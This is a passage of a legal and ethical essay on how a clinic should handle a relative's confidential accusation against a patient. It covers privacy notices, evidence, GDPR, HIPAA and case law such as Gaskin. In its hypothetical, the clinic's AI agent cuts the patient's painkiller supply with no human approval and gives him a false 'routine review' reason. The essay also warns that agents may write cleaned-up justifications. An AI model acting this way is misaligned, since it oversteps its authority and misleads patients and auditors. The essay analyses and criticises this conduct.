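When the notice appears matters as much as its wording. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo built a panel that appears after a user presses send but before the message leaves the browser. A clinic could show its notice at the same point, so that nothing reached its servers until Anna confirmed. But the panel only had to find items such as names and addresses planted in test documents, and an accusation against a relative is harder to recognise. A permanent notice above the message box would cover the cases the software misses.

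Therapists have long given warnings of this kind. The American Psychological Association's ethics code tells psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality and the foreseeable uses of what clients say, normally at the outset. Mediators can offer more than a warning, because the US *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) bar them from passing on what one side says in a private session without that side's consent.

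A mediator can promise this because a mediator decides nothing. A therapist warns clients about exceptions, such as a serious threat to someone's life, that most of them will never encounter. The clinic would ordinarily use Anna's message, so her notice has to begin by saying so. She is most like a relative who rings a doctor, a situation covered by the General Medical Council's *Confidentiality* (2017), the guidance for UK doctors. According to Medical Protection's *New GMC Confidentiality guidance*, doctors should not refuse to listen to relatives, but may need to tell them that confidentiality cannot be guaranteed if the conversation could influence the patient's treatment. Doctors must also avoid accidentally revealing anything about the patient. If the assistant told Anna it would look at Ben's painkillers, it would confirm that he takes them.

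A notice does not make Anna responsible for what happens to her message. Christakis cites a task force of European data protection authorities, which takes the view that a company may not shift its legal duties to users by warning them about what they type. The clinic must still protect a message she sends after reading the notice.

### Whether warnings make people say less

The best experiment on this is old and involves doctors. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a medical visit to 562 Californian teenagers. Of those who heard the doctor promise some form of confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. Fewer teenagers said they would return to a doctor who explained the exceptions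 to confidentiality (62%) than to one who promised it unconditionally (72%).

Warnings seem to change how people share with chatbots more than whether they do. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues gave ten computer science students tasks with invented personal data, first without and then with a panel that flagged sensitive details. Without the panel, eight students showed no concern for privacy. With it, nine tried to send sensitive details, but three of them then disguised everything the panel had flagged, five disguised some of it and one sent it all. Because every student used the panel second, practice may explain part of the change. Only one student looked for sensitive details that the panel had missed. One also said she was more careful with her own details than with other people's, which matters when the message is about a brother.

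Warnings can also make people more suspicious of the operator. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), four students expressed distrust of chatbot companies only after using a privacy tool.

Some people will confide in an AI no matter what the notice says. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 Americans who relied on chatbots for emotional support, some for several months. Many understood the risks but continued because they could not afford a therapist or did not want to burden friends. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that such users lack alternatives more than they lack information. That is a good reason to include a pharmacist's phone number in Anna's notice.

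None of these studies tested people who were reporting a relative, so we don't know how many warnings a clinic would lose by being honest. Tran and colleagues' findings give a rough idea of how much honesty matters to the people who speak. Sharing without notice scored about four points out of 100 lower than sharing with advance consent, while telling people without asking them made no detectable difference compared with advance consent. Participants minded secrecy about the collection, though the effect was small.

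### Four ways to handle the confidence

The clinic has to choose how it will treat such messages before it writes the notice, because each choice allows a different promise.

The clinic can refuse to receive concerns about other people. The assistant would explain that it cannot take them and give the pharmacist's number. This works only if the software stops the message before it leaves Anna's device, because once she has sent it, the accusation stays in the chat database and the log. If the message is stopped in time, refusal protects Anna from exposure and Ben from a false accusation. The risk is that Anna never calls, which would mostly endanger the people who might buy the tablets, but also Ben if he is in trouble. A clinic that offered no human alternative would also be doing what the guidance tells doctors not to do.

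The clinic can receive the message but keep it out of decisions. This suits a remark Anna makes in passing while discussing her own health. The software would have to block the agent from retrieving anything from her chats when it handles Ben's renewal, because the accusation could still influence a model that had been told to ignore it. The clinic can then make Anna its strongest promise, and Ben keeps his usual supply. But if one of his tablets kills someone, the clinic's records will show that it had a warning and did nothing. The clinic would also struggle to justify storing an accusation it has decided never to use. A pharmacist should therefore screen such messages for serious danger, Anna's notice should mention that exception, and the clinic should delete the rest quickly.

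A third option is to treat the message only as a reason to look for independent evidence. The agent would leave Ben's supply at 28 days and ask a pharmacist to investigate. The pharmacist could check how early he collects his medicine, ask him to bring in his remaining tablets for counting, or discuss a urine test to see whether he takes them. If the evidence clears him, he will have lost some time and may have found the checks demeaning. The clinic should then mark the accusation as unsupported or delete it so that it does not come up again at his next renewal. The risk to Anna is moderate, because a sudden request to count tablets may make Ben wonder who told the clinic about him.

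Finally, the clinic can use the message as evidence and record that it did so. The agent did this when it cut the supply to seven days, except that it told Ben about a routine review. If the clinic is open about using the message, Ben can dispute the accusation and an auditor can see how little evidence supported the decision. Anna bears most of the risk of exposure, so the clinic should do this only if she has seen a notice like the one above. Ben's treatment could also be reduced by mistake because of one unconfirmed message. This option is therefore hard to defend unless waiting for better evidence would be dangerous, and even then the cut should be temporary and a person should approve it.

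For most reports like Anna's, the best choice is to look for independent evidence. This lets the AI take her warning seriously without basing any decision about Ben on it. But the search creates a problem for the record.

### When the record gives a cleaned-up reason

Suppose Ben's count comes up short, the pharmacist reduces his supply, and the entry in the file reads "Supply reduced after tablet count." This is true and doesn't mention Anna, but a reader will assume that the count was routine and that the shortage was the only evidence against Ben. The clinic may still feel that it has protected Anna without harming anyone.

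Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 2% of the clinic's painkiller patients sell tablets, that a count catches 80% of sellers, and that 5% of honest patients also fail because they have lost or miscounted tablets. If the clinic counted the tablets of 1,000 patients chosen at random, 16 sellers and 49 honest patients would fail, so a patient who failed would have about a 25% chance of being a seller. Now suppose that 30% of patients reported by a relative are sellers. Out of 100 such patients, 24 sellers and three or four honest patients would fail, so the chance would be about 87%.

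If the pharmacist was confident enough to act only because of Anna's message, that message was part of the evidence, even if the file doesn't mention it. The clinic can test this by asking whether it would have made the same decision about a patient nobody had reported. If not, it used her message as evidence and must record that. Ben needs this on record too, because if the file cites only a tablet count, he could show that Anna was lying and still have no answer to the count.

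There has been a similar argument over "parallel construction" in US policing. In 2013, Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration was passing on tips from wiretaps, informants and intelligence intercepts. The unit told agents to leave it out of their reports and rebuild the case from another starting point. For example, police might use a traffic offence to justify stopping a car that the unit had already identified. Officials defended the practice as a lawful way to protect sources. Human Rights Watch (2018), in *Dark Side*, objected that defendants cannot challenge an illegal search or an unreliable informant if they never learn that either existed.

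The defence has some merit, since a source can be in real danger and the second set of evidence may be sound. But a court can't decide whether that evidence is independent if the file leaves out the first set. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents had entered a warehouse illegally, seen marijuana, and then obtained a warrant without mentioning the entry. The Supreme Court said the evidence could be used if the warrant had a genuinely independent source. It sent the case back to find out, among other things, whether what the agents had seen prompted them to seek the warrant.

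The clinic has less at stake than a criminal court, but an AI agent can produce a cleaned-up reason without being told to. An agent that must explain a decision without mentioning its source could easily write something like "routine review". If it does this often, an auditor will see a series of well-founded decisions and miss that they all began with relatives' accusations. The auditor would also miss any bias in which patients get reported.

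Police already have a more honest method. An application for a search warrant can state that an unnamed informant supplied a tip and explain why the police believe it. The clinic's record can do the same by showing that something is missing and where it is kept:

| Field | Example entry for Ben |
|---|---|
| What started the review | Information from another person, received on 3 March |
| Source | Sealed, with an entry number, a hash of the sealed text and the roles that may open it |
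| Would the review have happened anyway? | No |
| Evidence checked | Tablet count (short by 20), collection dates (normal), Ben's explanation |
| What the decision rests on | Tablet count and sealed information |
| Who decided | Pharmacist, after the agent referred the case |
| What Ben was told | The exact message |

The sealed entry holds Anna's words, her name and her relationship to Ben. "Information from another person" is vaguer than "family report" and just as true. The software should fill in the first two fields whenever the agent retrieves a memory from someone else's chat, so the model cannot leave them out. The evidence field must include results in Ben's favour, such as the normal collection dates. Anyone who prepares a shorter version for a particular reader may withhold a field but may not replace it with another reason.

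This record still reveals that somebody reported Ben, and he may guess immediately that it was Anna. The clinic can reduce that risk by counting tablets for a random sample of all its painkiller patients every month, so that being asked for a count doesn't show that someone reported the patient. The clinic can truthfully call Ben's count routine if he is chosen by chance, but not if a pharmacist moves him to the front of the queue because of what Anna said. If even a sealed entry would put Anna in danger, the clinic should keep her message out of the decision and wait for the random check.

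## Answering the person the decision was about

A sealed entry keeps Anna's name from most of the clinic's staff, but Ben has rights over the record that they don't have. In the EU, the right of access legally entitles him to see the data the clinic holds about him. He doesn't have to give a reason, and the clinic normally has a month to answer.

### What Ben can ask for

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles Ben to a copy of his personal data, which includes more than his medical file. Anna's accusation is his data because it is about him, even though it is in the chat log under her account. So is the agent's conclusion that he might be selling his tablets. Under a 2023 EU judgment, *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde and CRIF*, a copy means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, and the organisation has to supply whole documents or extracts only where the person needs them to use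 their rights. The clinic can therefore write out the accusation once instead of giving Ben all 24 copies or the log files themselves.

Ben can also ask where the accusation came from. When data about a person came from elsewhere, Article 15(1)(g) entitles that person to "any available information as to their source". Here that includes Anna's name. In 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar request from a tenant who wanted to know who had complained about smells and vermin. The court treated the informant's identity as information about the source, and the landlord could withhold it only after weighing both sides' interests.

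Article 14 requires the clinic to tell Ben about the data and their source even if he never asks, normally within a month of obtaining them. The clinic may withhold this information if disclosure would seriously impair the purpose of using the data, which could justify waiting until a pharmacist has counted his tablets. It may also withhold information covered by a legal duty of professional secrecy. That could protect Anna's name if national law extends medical secrecy to what one patient says about another.

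Article 15(1)(h) gives Ben a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a system makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The decision to cut Ben's supply meets the first condition because the agent made it and no pharmacist approved it. The clinic might argue that the effect isn't significant because he still gets the same amount of medicine overall. Ben could answer that having to collect it four times as often, while in pain, is a significant effect.

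If Ben is right, an accurate explanation from the clinic may show that the agent should never have decided alone. Article 22 generally forbids such decisions when they rest on health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest.

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation in Article 86, which is already in force. A person can ask the organisation using a high-risk system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as that decision relied on the system's output. But Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and only where EU law does not already provide the same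 right. Annex III includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Ben could argue that this describes a public clinic's agent, although changing a prescription looks more like a clinical judgment than an eligibility decision.

### How far Anna's rights limit the answer

Under Article 15(4), the right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Anna's name and the fact that she reported her brother are her personal data, so the clinic can sometimes leave them out.

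This limit is worded to cover only the copy, which would let Ben get Anna's name by asking for the source instead. But Recital 63, which explains the purpose of the right of access, applies the same limit to access as a whole, and a court would probably do so too. Under the recital, protecting others should not lead to a refusal of all information, so the clinic has to answer Ben even if it withholds the name. The GDPR does not specify who decides when Anna refuses and Ben insists.

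### The file on Graham Gaskin

The closest precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gaskin v. the United Kingdom* (1989). Liverpool City Council took Graham Gaskin into care in 1960, when he was nine months old, after his mother died. He spent most of his childhood in care, largely with foster parents, and later said he had been ill-treated there. As an adult, he wanted to know where he had lived, with whom and in what conditions.

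The council's file contained 352 documents from 46 contributors. Most came from people such as doctors, teachers, police officers, social workers and foster parents, and the council treated everything they wrote as confidential. Gaskin first asked the English courts for the file because he planned to sue the council for negligence. In 1980 a High Court judge refused without reading it, finding that the child-care service needed confidentiality to work properly, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

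The council later wrote to the contributors to ask for their consent. Nineteen of them, about 41%, agreed, and in May 1986 the council released to Gaskin the 65 documents they had supplied, which made up only about 18% of the file. Some of those who refused said that disclosure could harm third parties, and others said that too much time had passed for them to remember what they had written. When Gaskin's solicitors questioned the refusals, the director of social services replied that contributors had absolute discretion and that their reasons were "irrelevant whether they are good, bad or indifferent".

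Gaskin won in Strasbourg by eleven votes to six. The court accepted that confidentiality helps public bodies get reliable information and can protect other people, and that a country may make access depend on the contributor's consent. But it held that an independent authority must make the final decision if a contributor refuses or does not answer, and Gaskin had no such authority to turn to. The court awarded him £5,000 for distress but did not order the council to release anything. It noted no evidence that an independent body would have released the remaining documents.

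Five of the dissenting judges objected that such an authority could disclose a confidence without the agreement of the person who gave it. They thought this was unfair to the contributors, and that it was wrong to change the conditions after people had contributed. The sixth dissenter, Judge Walsh, held that the right to private life was not involved because Gaskin wanted the documents for a damages claim.

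The five judges were right about the harm to contributors. If someone else can override Anna's condition, the clinic cannot truthfully promise to keep it. But without an independent decision, every accuser has a veto, including one who lied. The objection about changing the conditions is weaker for a new system, since the clinic can warn people before they speak. A warning is less help to a relative who faces violence, because she could suffer the same harm even if she knew the risk.

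Ben's claim differs from Gaskin's in ways that help and hurt him. Gaskin did not say that anyone had used the file against him. The court contrasted his case with *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), in which the state had stored and passed on secret information about a man and refused him a chance to refute it. Ben is closer to Leander, because the agent used the accusation to reduce his supply. But Leander lost, because the court accepted that national security justified the secrecy. A clinic would need a different justification, such as danger to Anna. Ben's interest in one prescribing decision may also weigh less than Gaskin's vital interest in understanding his own childhood. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states directly, so it applies more clearly to a public clinic than to a private one.

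### Explanations and sealed review

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave EU data protection law its own form of independent decision. A mobile phone operator had turned away a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford €10 a month. When CK asked the credit company for an explanation, it gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. Ben had a similar experience when the agent cut his supply to seven days and told him about a routine review.

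The court held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to let people understand which of their data the system used, and a company cannot avoid this by saying that its system is complex. The court suggested that for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

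The clinic therefore should not answer Ben by sending him a transcript or reasoning trace. Withholding them also helps protect Anna, whose name appears throughout both. The clinic could instead tell him that without a report from another person, his supply would have stayed at 28 days. This explains the decision better than pages of logs, but it also reveals that somebody reported him. The clinic cannot honestly explain the decision without revealing that.

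The harder part of the case concerned other people's data. An expert advising the Vienna court thought CK could check the company's account only by comparing her score with other people's scores, calculated in the same way over the surrounding twelve months. The company objected that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access that would expose one.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled out that kind of blanket exclusion, because EU law requires someone to weigh the interests in each case. If a company believes that the information contains other people's protected data or trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. In this sealed review, the authority or court sees the whole record and decides how much of it the person asking may see. It may allow full disclosure, so Anna has no guarantee that her name will stay sealed.

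The people whose scores might have helped CK had not accused her of anything. Anna's message is the reason for the decision about Ben, so he has a stronger claim to know about it, and she is in more danger if he does. The ruling refers to third parties' data in general, so it probably covers Anna's, but it gives little guidance on how to weigh an accusation.

It is also unclear whether a company must send the data over unprompted or only after a complaint, since CK's dispute was already before a court. Read literally, the ruling requires the company to send the data whenever it considers them protected. But an authority could hardly deal with a sealed file from every organisation that redacts a name. A cautious clinic would tell Ben what kind of information it has withheld, offer to send that information to the authority, and send it as soon as he disputes the answer. If the authority has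 instructions for such cases, the clinic should follow them.

### When a pharmacist makes the decision

The ruling interprets Article 15(1)(h), so its duties to explain and to refer apply to solely automated decisions. If the agent had passed the case to a pharmacist, who investigated and reduced the supply, Ben might have no right to an explanation under that provision, which would be odd given that the decision had better oversight.

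Ben would still keep his rights to a copy of his data and to know its source, because they do not depend on how the clinic made the decision. The court took its balancing rule from *CRIF*, which concerned ordinary copies of data. It took the idea of a judge inspecting third-party data from *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), which arose from an ordinary lawsuit. A data protection authority can also demand any personal data it needs for its work, and its staff have a duty of professional secrecy. So a sealed review is also available for a pharmacist's decision once Ben complains. It remains doubtful whether the clinic must start one itself.

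A pharmacist's signature does not always exempt a decision from the rule either. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. A pharmacist who sees only "family report" and an approve button would lack them too.

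The clinic can avoid arguing about this by giving Ben the same explanation in both cases. It needs a proper record of the reasons anyway, for an auditor.

### British and American rules on sources

The UK has a more detailed test for information about other people, in paragraph 16 of Schedule 2 to the Data Protection Act 2018. An organisation need not disclose information to the extent that this would reveal data about another identifiable person. It must still disclose if that person consents, or if disclosure without consent is reasonable. In judging what is reasonable, it has to consider all the relevant circumstances, including:

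- the type of information;
- any duty of confidentiality to the other person;
- any steps it has taken to get their consent;
- whether they are capable of consenting;
- any express refusal.

The Act specifically counts information that identifies someone as a source as information about that person. It also takes account of what the person asking is likely to know or find out. The phrase "family report" could therefore identify Anna in law, even though a stranger couldn't tell who it referred to.

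Several of these points favour Anna. The clinic owes her confidentiality as a patient, and she asked it to keep her name out. But her refusal is only one factor. In *B v General Medical Council* (2018), decided under the previous Act, which had a similar test, the English Court of Appeal allowed a regulator to give a patient a report on his doctor's care even though the doctor objected. The report contained personal data about them both. Most of what Ben needs from Anna's message is about him alone, so the clinic could give him the accusation and withhold the name.

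Two American laws protect some sources more firmly, though neither covers an ordinary private clinic. One of them, the Privacy Act of 1974, applies to federal agencies and lets them exempt certain investigative files from access. If an agency denies someone a benefit because of an exempt law enforcement file, it generally has to show them the material, but it may remove whatever would reveal a source who was expressly promised confidentiality. An implied promise is not enough for information collected since the Act took effect. It is unclear whether a chatbot's reassurance could count as an express promise, which is another reason to use fixed wording.

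Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and others must normally disclose their sources to the person concerned. They may withhold sources used only for an "investigative consumer report", which draws on interviews with neighbours, friends or associates about someone's character or way of life. A person who sues under the Act can still seek those sources' names through the court.

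The same Act bars the reporting company from including adverse information from an interview with a friend or neighbour unless it has followed reasonable procedures to confirm the information with another source who has independent, direct knowledge, or the person interviewed is the best possible source. Congress thus protected the informant's name and also required some check on the accusation, and a clinic could sensibly adopt both rules.

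### Proposed changes to the right of access

Ben's right of access in the EU may soon narrow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests when people abuse them "for purposes other than the protection of their data". At present a patient can request a first copy of their medical records in order to sue, as the EU's court confirmed in *FT* (2023), a patient's dispute with a dentist. Turki reports a trade union institute's warning that employers could use the change to resist requests from workers gathering evidence for a dispute. Ben's clinic could try to resist his request in the same way if he were preparing a complaint.

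The member states' governments have considered a narrower version in the Council. A June draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would have required the organisation to demonstrate an "abusive intention". Its examples include offering to drop a request in return for a benefit and using a request to adversely affect a court case, both of which are far from an honest question about a prescription.

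A blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped that draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), a digital rights group's account of the negotiations. But the Council agreed a position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, explains that negotiations between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. On 17 November the package was still before Parliament. The existing right of access therefore still applies, and the clinic should not refuse Ben because of a draft.

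The package could also make automated decisions easier to justify. Under the June draft, an organisation may use one where it is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) had welcomed the apparent removal of a broader plan to restructure Article 22. Neither change would remove the separate restriction on decisions based on health data.

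### Whether an anonymous accusation can be fair

All these tests require someone to weigh Anna's interests against Ben's, so it matters how much Ben loses by not knowing who accused him. The European Court of Human Rights explained this loss most clearly in a criminal case, *Kostovski v. the Netherlands* (1989). A man had been convicted of bank robbery largely on the statements of anonymous witnesses, and the court found his trial unfair. It reasoned that a defendant who does not know who a witness is may be unable to show that the witness is prejudiced, hostile or unreliable.

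In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the same court later considered the cases of foreigners whom Britain had detained as suspected terrorists, partly on secret evidence. Some could contest their detention effectively because the evidence they had seen contained specific allegations, such as meetings at stated times and places. Others had seen little more than general assertions, and the court held that this was unfair. If that reasoning applies to Ben, details of what he is supposed to have done may help him more than a name would.

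A clinic sometimes has to act on a suspicion too weak to convict anyone. Fraud hotlines and child protection services also accept anonymous reports, because people who fear retaliation might otherwise stay silent. These are good reasons to let Anna's message start an inquiry, but the more the clinic relies on what she said, the more Ben needs to know who said it.

Independent evidence reduces this need, but not always by as much as it seems. In the previous section's invented figures, a patient who failed a tablet count after a relative's report had about an 87% chance of being a seller. That assumed 30 out of 100 reported patients were sellers. If the relative was quarrelling with the patient, and only 5 out of 100 patients reported in such circumstances were sellers, four of those five would fail the count, along with about five honest patients. The chance that a patient who failed was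 a seller would then drop to about 46%. Ben could have mentioned such a quarrel if he had known who reported him.

A sealed review only partly solves this. The reviewer would see Anna's name but would not know that she and Ben are fighting over money. The clinic or the reviewer can ask Ben whether anyone might have a reason to make a false report about him, then compare his answer with the sealed name without telling him whether he guessed correctly. This works less well if Ben does not know that the person holds a grudge.

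A workable rule is that the clinic should not use an accusation against Ben unless it can tell him enough to answer it. The main exception is immediate danger, which can justify a temporary cut to his medicine. Under this rule, the clinic will not act on some accurate warnings, and the people who buy the tablets may be harmed. But without it, anyone with a grudge could have a patient's medicine restricted for as long as they stayed anonymous.

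### Answering the request

The clinic can deal with Ben's request in this order:

1. **Separate the data.** Search the chat database, the agent's memory and the logs as well as Ben's file. Sort what they contain into information about Ben, information about Anna and sentences that concern both. "Ben is selling his painkillers" can go to Ben, while "my brother is selling his painkillers" needs rewording. Suspend any deletion that would remove the material before he gets an answer.

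2. **Seek consent.** Ask Anna whether the clinic may disclose her name or her wording, and whether she fears any harm. Use a channel that Ben cannot see. The question can itself expose Ben, because it suggests that he has asked for his records, so the message should not mention his request or his treatment. It is safer to record her wishes when she first sends the report. She may change her mind later, and silence is not consent.

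3. **Weigh the interests.** Consider the danger to Anna, what the clinic told her, how much the decision depended on her and whether Ben can answer the accusation without her name. Evidence that she lied would count heavily in his favour. Someone who did not make the original decision should do this.

4. **Disclose in part.** Give Ben everything about him that the clinic can separate from Anna. Tell him that it has withheld something and why, in terms that do not point to her. Before the letter goes out, someone should check whether he could work out the source from what remains, which a later section explains how to test. The exceptions for health records, which the next section covers, may also apply.

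5. **Refer the dispute.** If Ben objects, offer the sealed entry to the data protection authority or the court. A decision by the clinic's own privacy officer would not satisfy *Gaskin*, because the officer works for the clinic. Even if Ben does not object, the letter must tell him that he can complain to the authority or go to court.

6. **Record the reasons.** Keep the exact answer, the name of the person who decided and the considerations on each side. These notes will identify Anna, so they belong with the sealed entry and not in Ben's file.

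Suppose that Anna has refused consent, that she gave no details about the sales, and that a pharmacist has now reviewed the case. The clinic could write:

> Dear Ben, you asked why we now give you seven days of painkillers at a time instead of 28. Another person told us that you were selling your tablets. They did not say when, how many or to whom, and nobody had confirmed the report. When your prescription came up for renewal, our AI system used the report and reduced your supply as a precaution. No pharmacist approved this. Without the report, you would still have received 28 days' supply. We told you that the change followed a routine review. That was wrong, and we are sorry. A pharmacist has put your supply back to 28 days and stopped the AI system from using the report. We would like to hear your side. Has anyone else ever collected, looked after or used your tablets? Could anyone have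 a reason to make a false report about you? You can also bring in your remaining tablets for us to count. We will write to you with the result by the end of next month. We enclose a copy of your data, with details of how we use it. We have left out information that could identify the person who made the report. If you tell us you disagree, we will give that information to the data protection authority, which can decide whether you should see it. You can also complain to the authority yourself or go to court.

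The letter meets the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It names the information the agent used, describes what the agent did with it and explains what would have happened otherwise. It also corrects the false reason, which Ben might have spent weeks trying to answer.

The more difficult test is whether the letter would help him if the accusation were false. If Anna invented it during their quarrel over money, he can mention the quarrel, and the pharmacist can take it into account without confirming her name. A correct tablet count would also support him, though it would not prove that he had never sold any. If Anna misunderstood something, he can explain it when asked whether other people handle his tablets. For example, she may have seen him hand a packet to a neighbour to look after while he travelled.

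The letter to Ben still cannot include what Anna saw, because she did not describe it in her message. A pharmacist could ask her, but if she answered "in Mum's kitchen last Sunday", passing that on would reveal to Ben who had reported him. The clinic could leave out the place and ask him whether he had given tablets to anyone that weekend. If he denied it and the clinic had no other evidence, he would need the full details to go further. The clinic would then have to get Anna's consent to share them, ask the authority to decide, or drop the accusation.

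If the clinic had kept Ben's supply at seven days, the same letter would fail the test, because he would have to disprove a sale with no date, buyer or named witness while collecting his medicine every week.

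## Answering a patient who asks for the clinical record

Relatives have long told doctors things that patients leave out, such as how much someone drinks or that they have stopped taking their tablets. Doctors write this down, and patients have gained the right to read what doctors write. The medical profession therefore had to decide how to treat a relative's confidence long before AI agents existed. The most specific answer comes from the US. If Anna and Ben's clinic were there, his request would fall under a rule in HIPAA, the health privacy law, that has an exception for almost exactly their situation.

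Under section 164.524 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Access of individuals to protected health information* (2020), patients may inspect and copy health information about themselves, with some exceptions, and the clinic has 30 days to respond. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is shortening this to 15 days. HHS scheduled the new rule for publication on 19 November 2026, and clinics must comply 240 days after publication, in mid-July 2027. An American clinic should check the details below against the new rule before then.

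### Which of the agent's records Ben can see

The right covers only information in a "designated record set". Under *Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, a clinic's set contains its medical and billing records about patients, and any other group of records it uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals.

An early draft of the rule covered only records that an organisation retrieved by the patient's name or number. HHS dropped that condition, and its commentary, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, explains that coverage depends on how the organisation uses the information. Because the agent used Anna's message to reduce Ben's supply, he can probably obtain it under the final rule, even though it is filed under her account. The draft would probably have excluded it.

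According to the same commentary, a group of records counts if the clinic uses it to make decisions about any patient, even if that patient isn't the one asking. Suppose the clinic had kept Anna's message but barred the agent from using it in Ben's care. Ben could still claim access to the message if it stayed in the memory store that the agent searches for other patients. To keep such messages out of the set, the clinic would need a separate store that it doesn't use to make decisions about any patient.

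Records used only to improve the clinic's work are usually outside the set. HHS guidance, last reviewed in August 2025, gives quality-control records and staff performance evaluations as examples. An auditor's notes on a sample of changed prescriptions would normally be outside the set too, but Ben could still see the prescription records that the auditor had read.

The reasoning trace is harder to classify. The clinic could say that it stores traces for debugging and that nobody uses the stored copy to decide anything, so a trace resembles a quality-control record. Ben could answer that the model reached its decision while writing the trace. Green and colleagues' evidence that models' answers depend partly on their traces supports him to some extent. HHS did not have this kind of record in mind when it wrote the definition in 2000, but it wanted patients to have a fair chance to know what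 information may affect decisions about them. Ben has the better argument, because only the trace contains the full reason for the cut. If a pharmacist opens the trace to confirm the cut, or the agent searches old traces at the next renewal, the clinic loses most of its argument because the stored copy is then used in making decisions.

Records that a contractor holds for the clinic can also be part of the set, so the clinic can't refuse the request just because another company hosts the log. A patient's right of access lasts only as long as the clinic keeps the record, so the clinic can delete traces on a schedule. However, many US states require clinics to keep medical records for years, and those laws may cover a trace that the software files in Ben's chart. The clinic must also document which record sets patients can access, so it should classify its agent's logs before anyone asks for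 them.

### A source who spoke in confidence

A clinic may refuse a patient access to information it obtained "under a promise of confidentiality" from someone other than a healthcare provider, if access would be reasonably likely to reveal the source. HHS's 2017 guidance page *What options do family members of an adult patient with mental illness* gives the example of a concerned relative. The exception lets families share safety information without fear of damaging their relationship with the patient.

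Anna is not a provider, so she meets the first condition. Whether she met it would be less clear if she were a nurse who had written to the clinic as Ben's sister. HHS left providers out because it thinks patients are entitled to whatever the healthcare system generates about them. By the same reasoning, the agent's own conclusion that Ben might be selling tablets is not something the clinic obtained from Anna. Ben should receive it unless its wording would reveal her as the source.

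It is less certain that anyone promised Anna anything. She asked the assistant to keep her name out of it, and the clinic then used her information. HHS's commentary on access, also in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, describes the exception as protecting "implicit or explicit" promises. Anna could argue that the clinic accepted her condition by acting on her message without objecting. The clinic's critics could reply that the clinic didn't promise anything just because she set a condition, and that no employee had read the message. Anna's argument is reasonable, because a receptionist who heard the same request and said nothing would have given her the same impression. But the clinic should not make her protection depend on that argument.

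The notice suggested earlier creates a problem here. It tells Anna that the clinic cannot promise that Ben will never learn her name. That is honest, but an American clinic that said nothing more might lose this exception, because it would have declined to make the promise on which the exception depends. It could add a promise that it is able to keep:

> If the patient asks for their records, we promise to withhold your name and anything likely to reveal it, unless a court or another law requires us to disclose them.

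Anna must see this before she sends the message, because the clinic does not obtain information under a promise it makes afterwards. The qualification about other laws is needed because a state may give patients wider access than HIPAA does.

The last condition depends on what Ben could work out, so deleting Anna's name may not be enough. If she is the only person who could have seen him sell tablets, the accusation itself identifies her, and the clinic may withhold the accusation too. Ben would then learn nothing about the evidence against him.

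He would also have no right to a review of the refusal, though he could complain to the clinic or to HHS. When HHS proposed this exception, some people objected that clinics could abuse it, and that patients have more need to see information from confidential sources because it may be less reliable. HHS accepted that such information could be wrong, but it feared that open access would damage trust between clinicians and the people who confide in them. It thought the risk of abuse was lower because the exception did not cover information from providers. That limit does not help Ben, because the person who may have lied about him is his sister, not a provider.

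Patients can normally ask a clinic to amend a record, but the clinic may refuse if the access rules do not let the patient see it. So if the clinic withholds Anna's accusation from Ben, he also loses his right to have it corrected. A clinic that relies on this exception should itself check the accusation and correct the record if necessary.

The clinic does not have to refuse, since HHS describes all the grounds for refusal as optional and expects organisations to use them "rarely, if at all". A clinic that wants to be fair to Ben can offer him an independent review anyway, like the one Graham Gaskin won the right to at the European Court of Human Rights.

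### Refusals because of harm

Two other grounds depend on harm instead of a promise. A clinic may withhold information if a licensed health professional judges that access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, including the patient's. It may also withhold information that mentions another person who isn't a provider, if the professional judges that access is reasonably likely to cause that person substantial harm, which can be emotional or psychological. HHS had in mind records of group therapy and of inherited illnesses.

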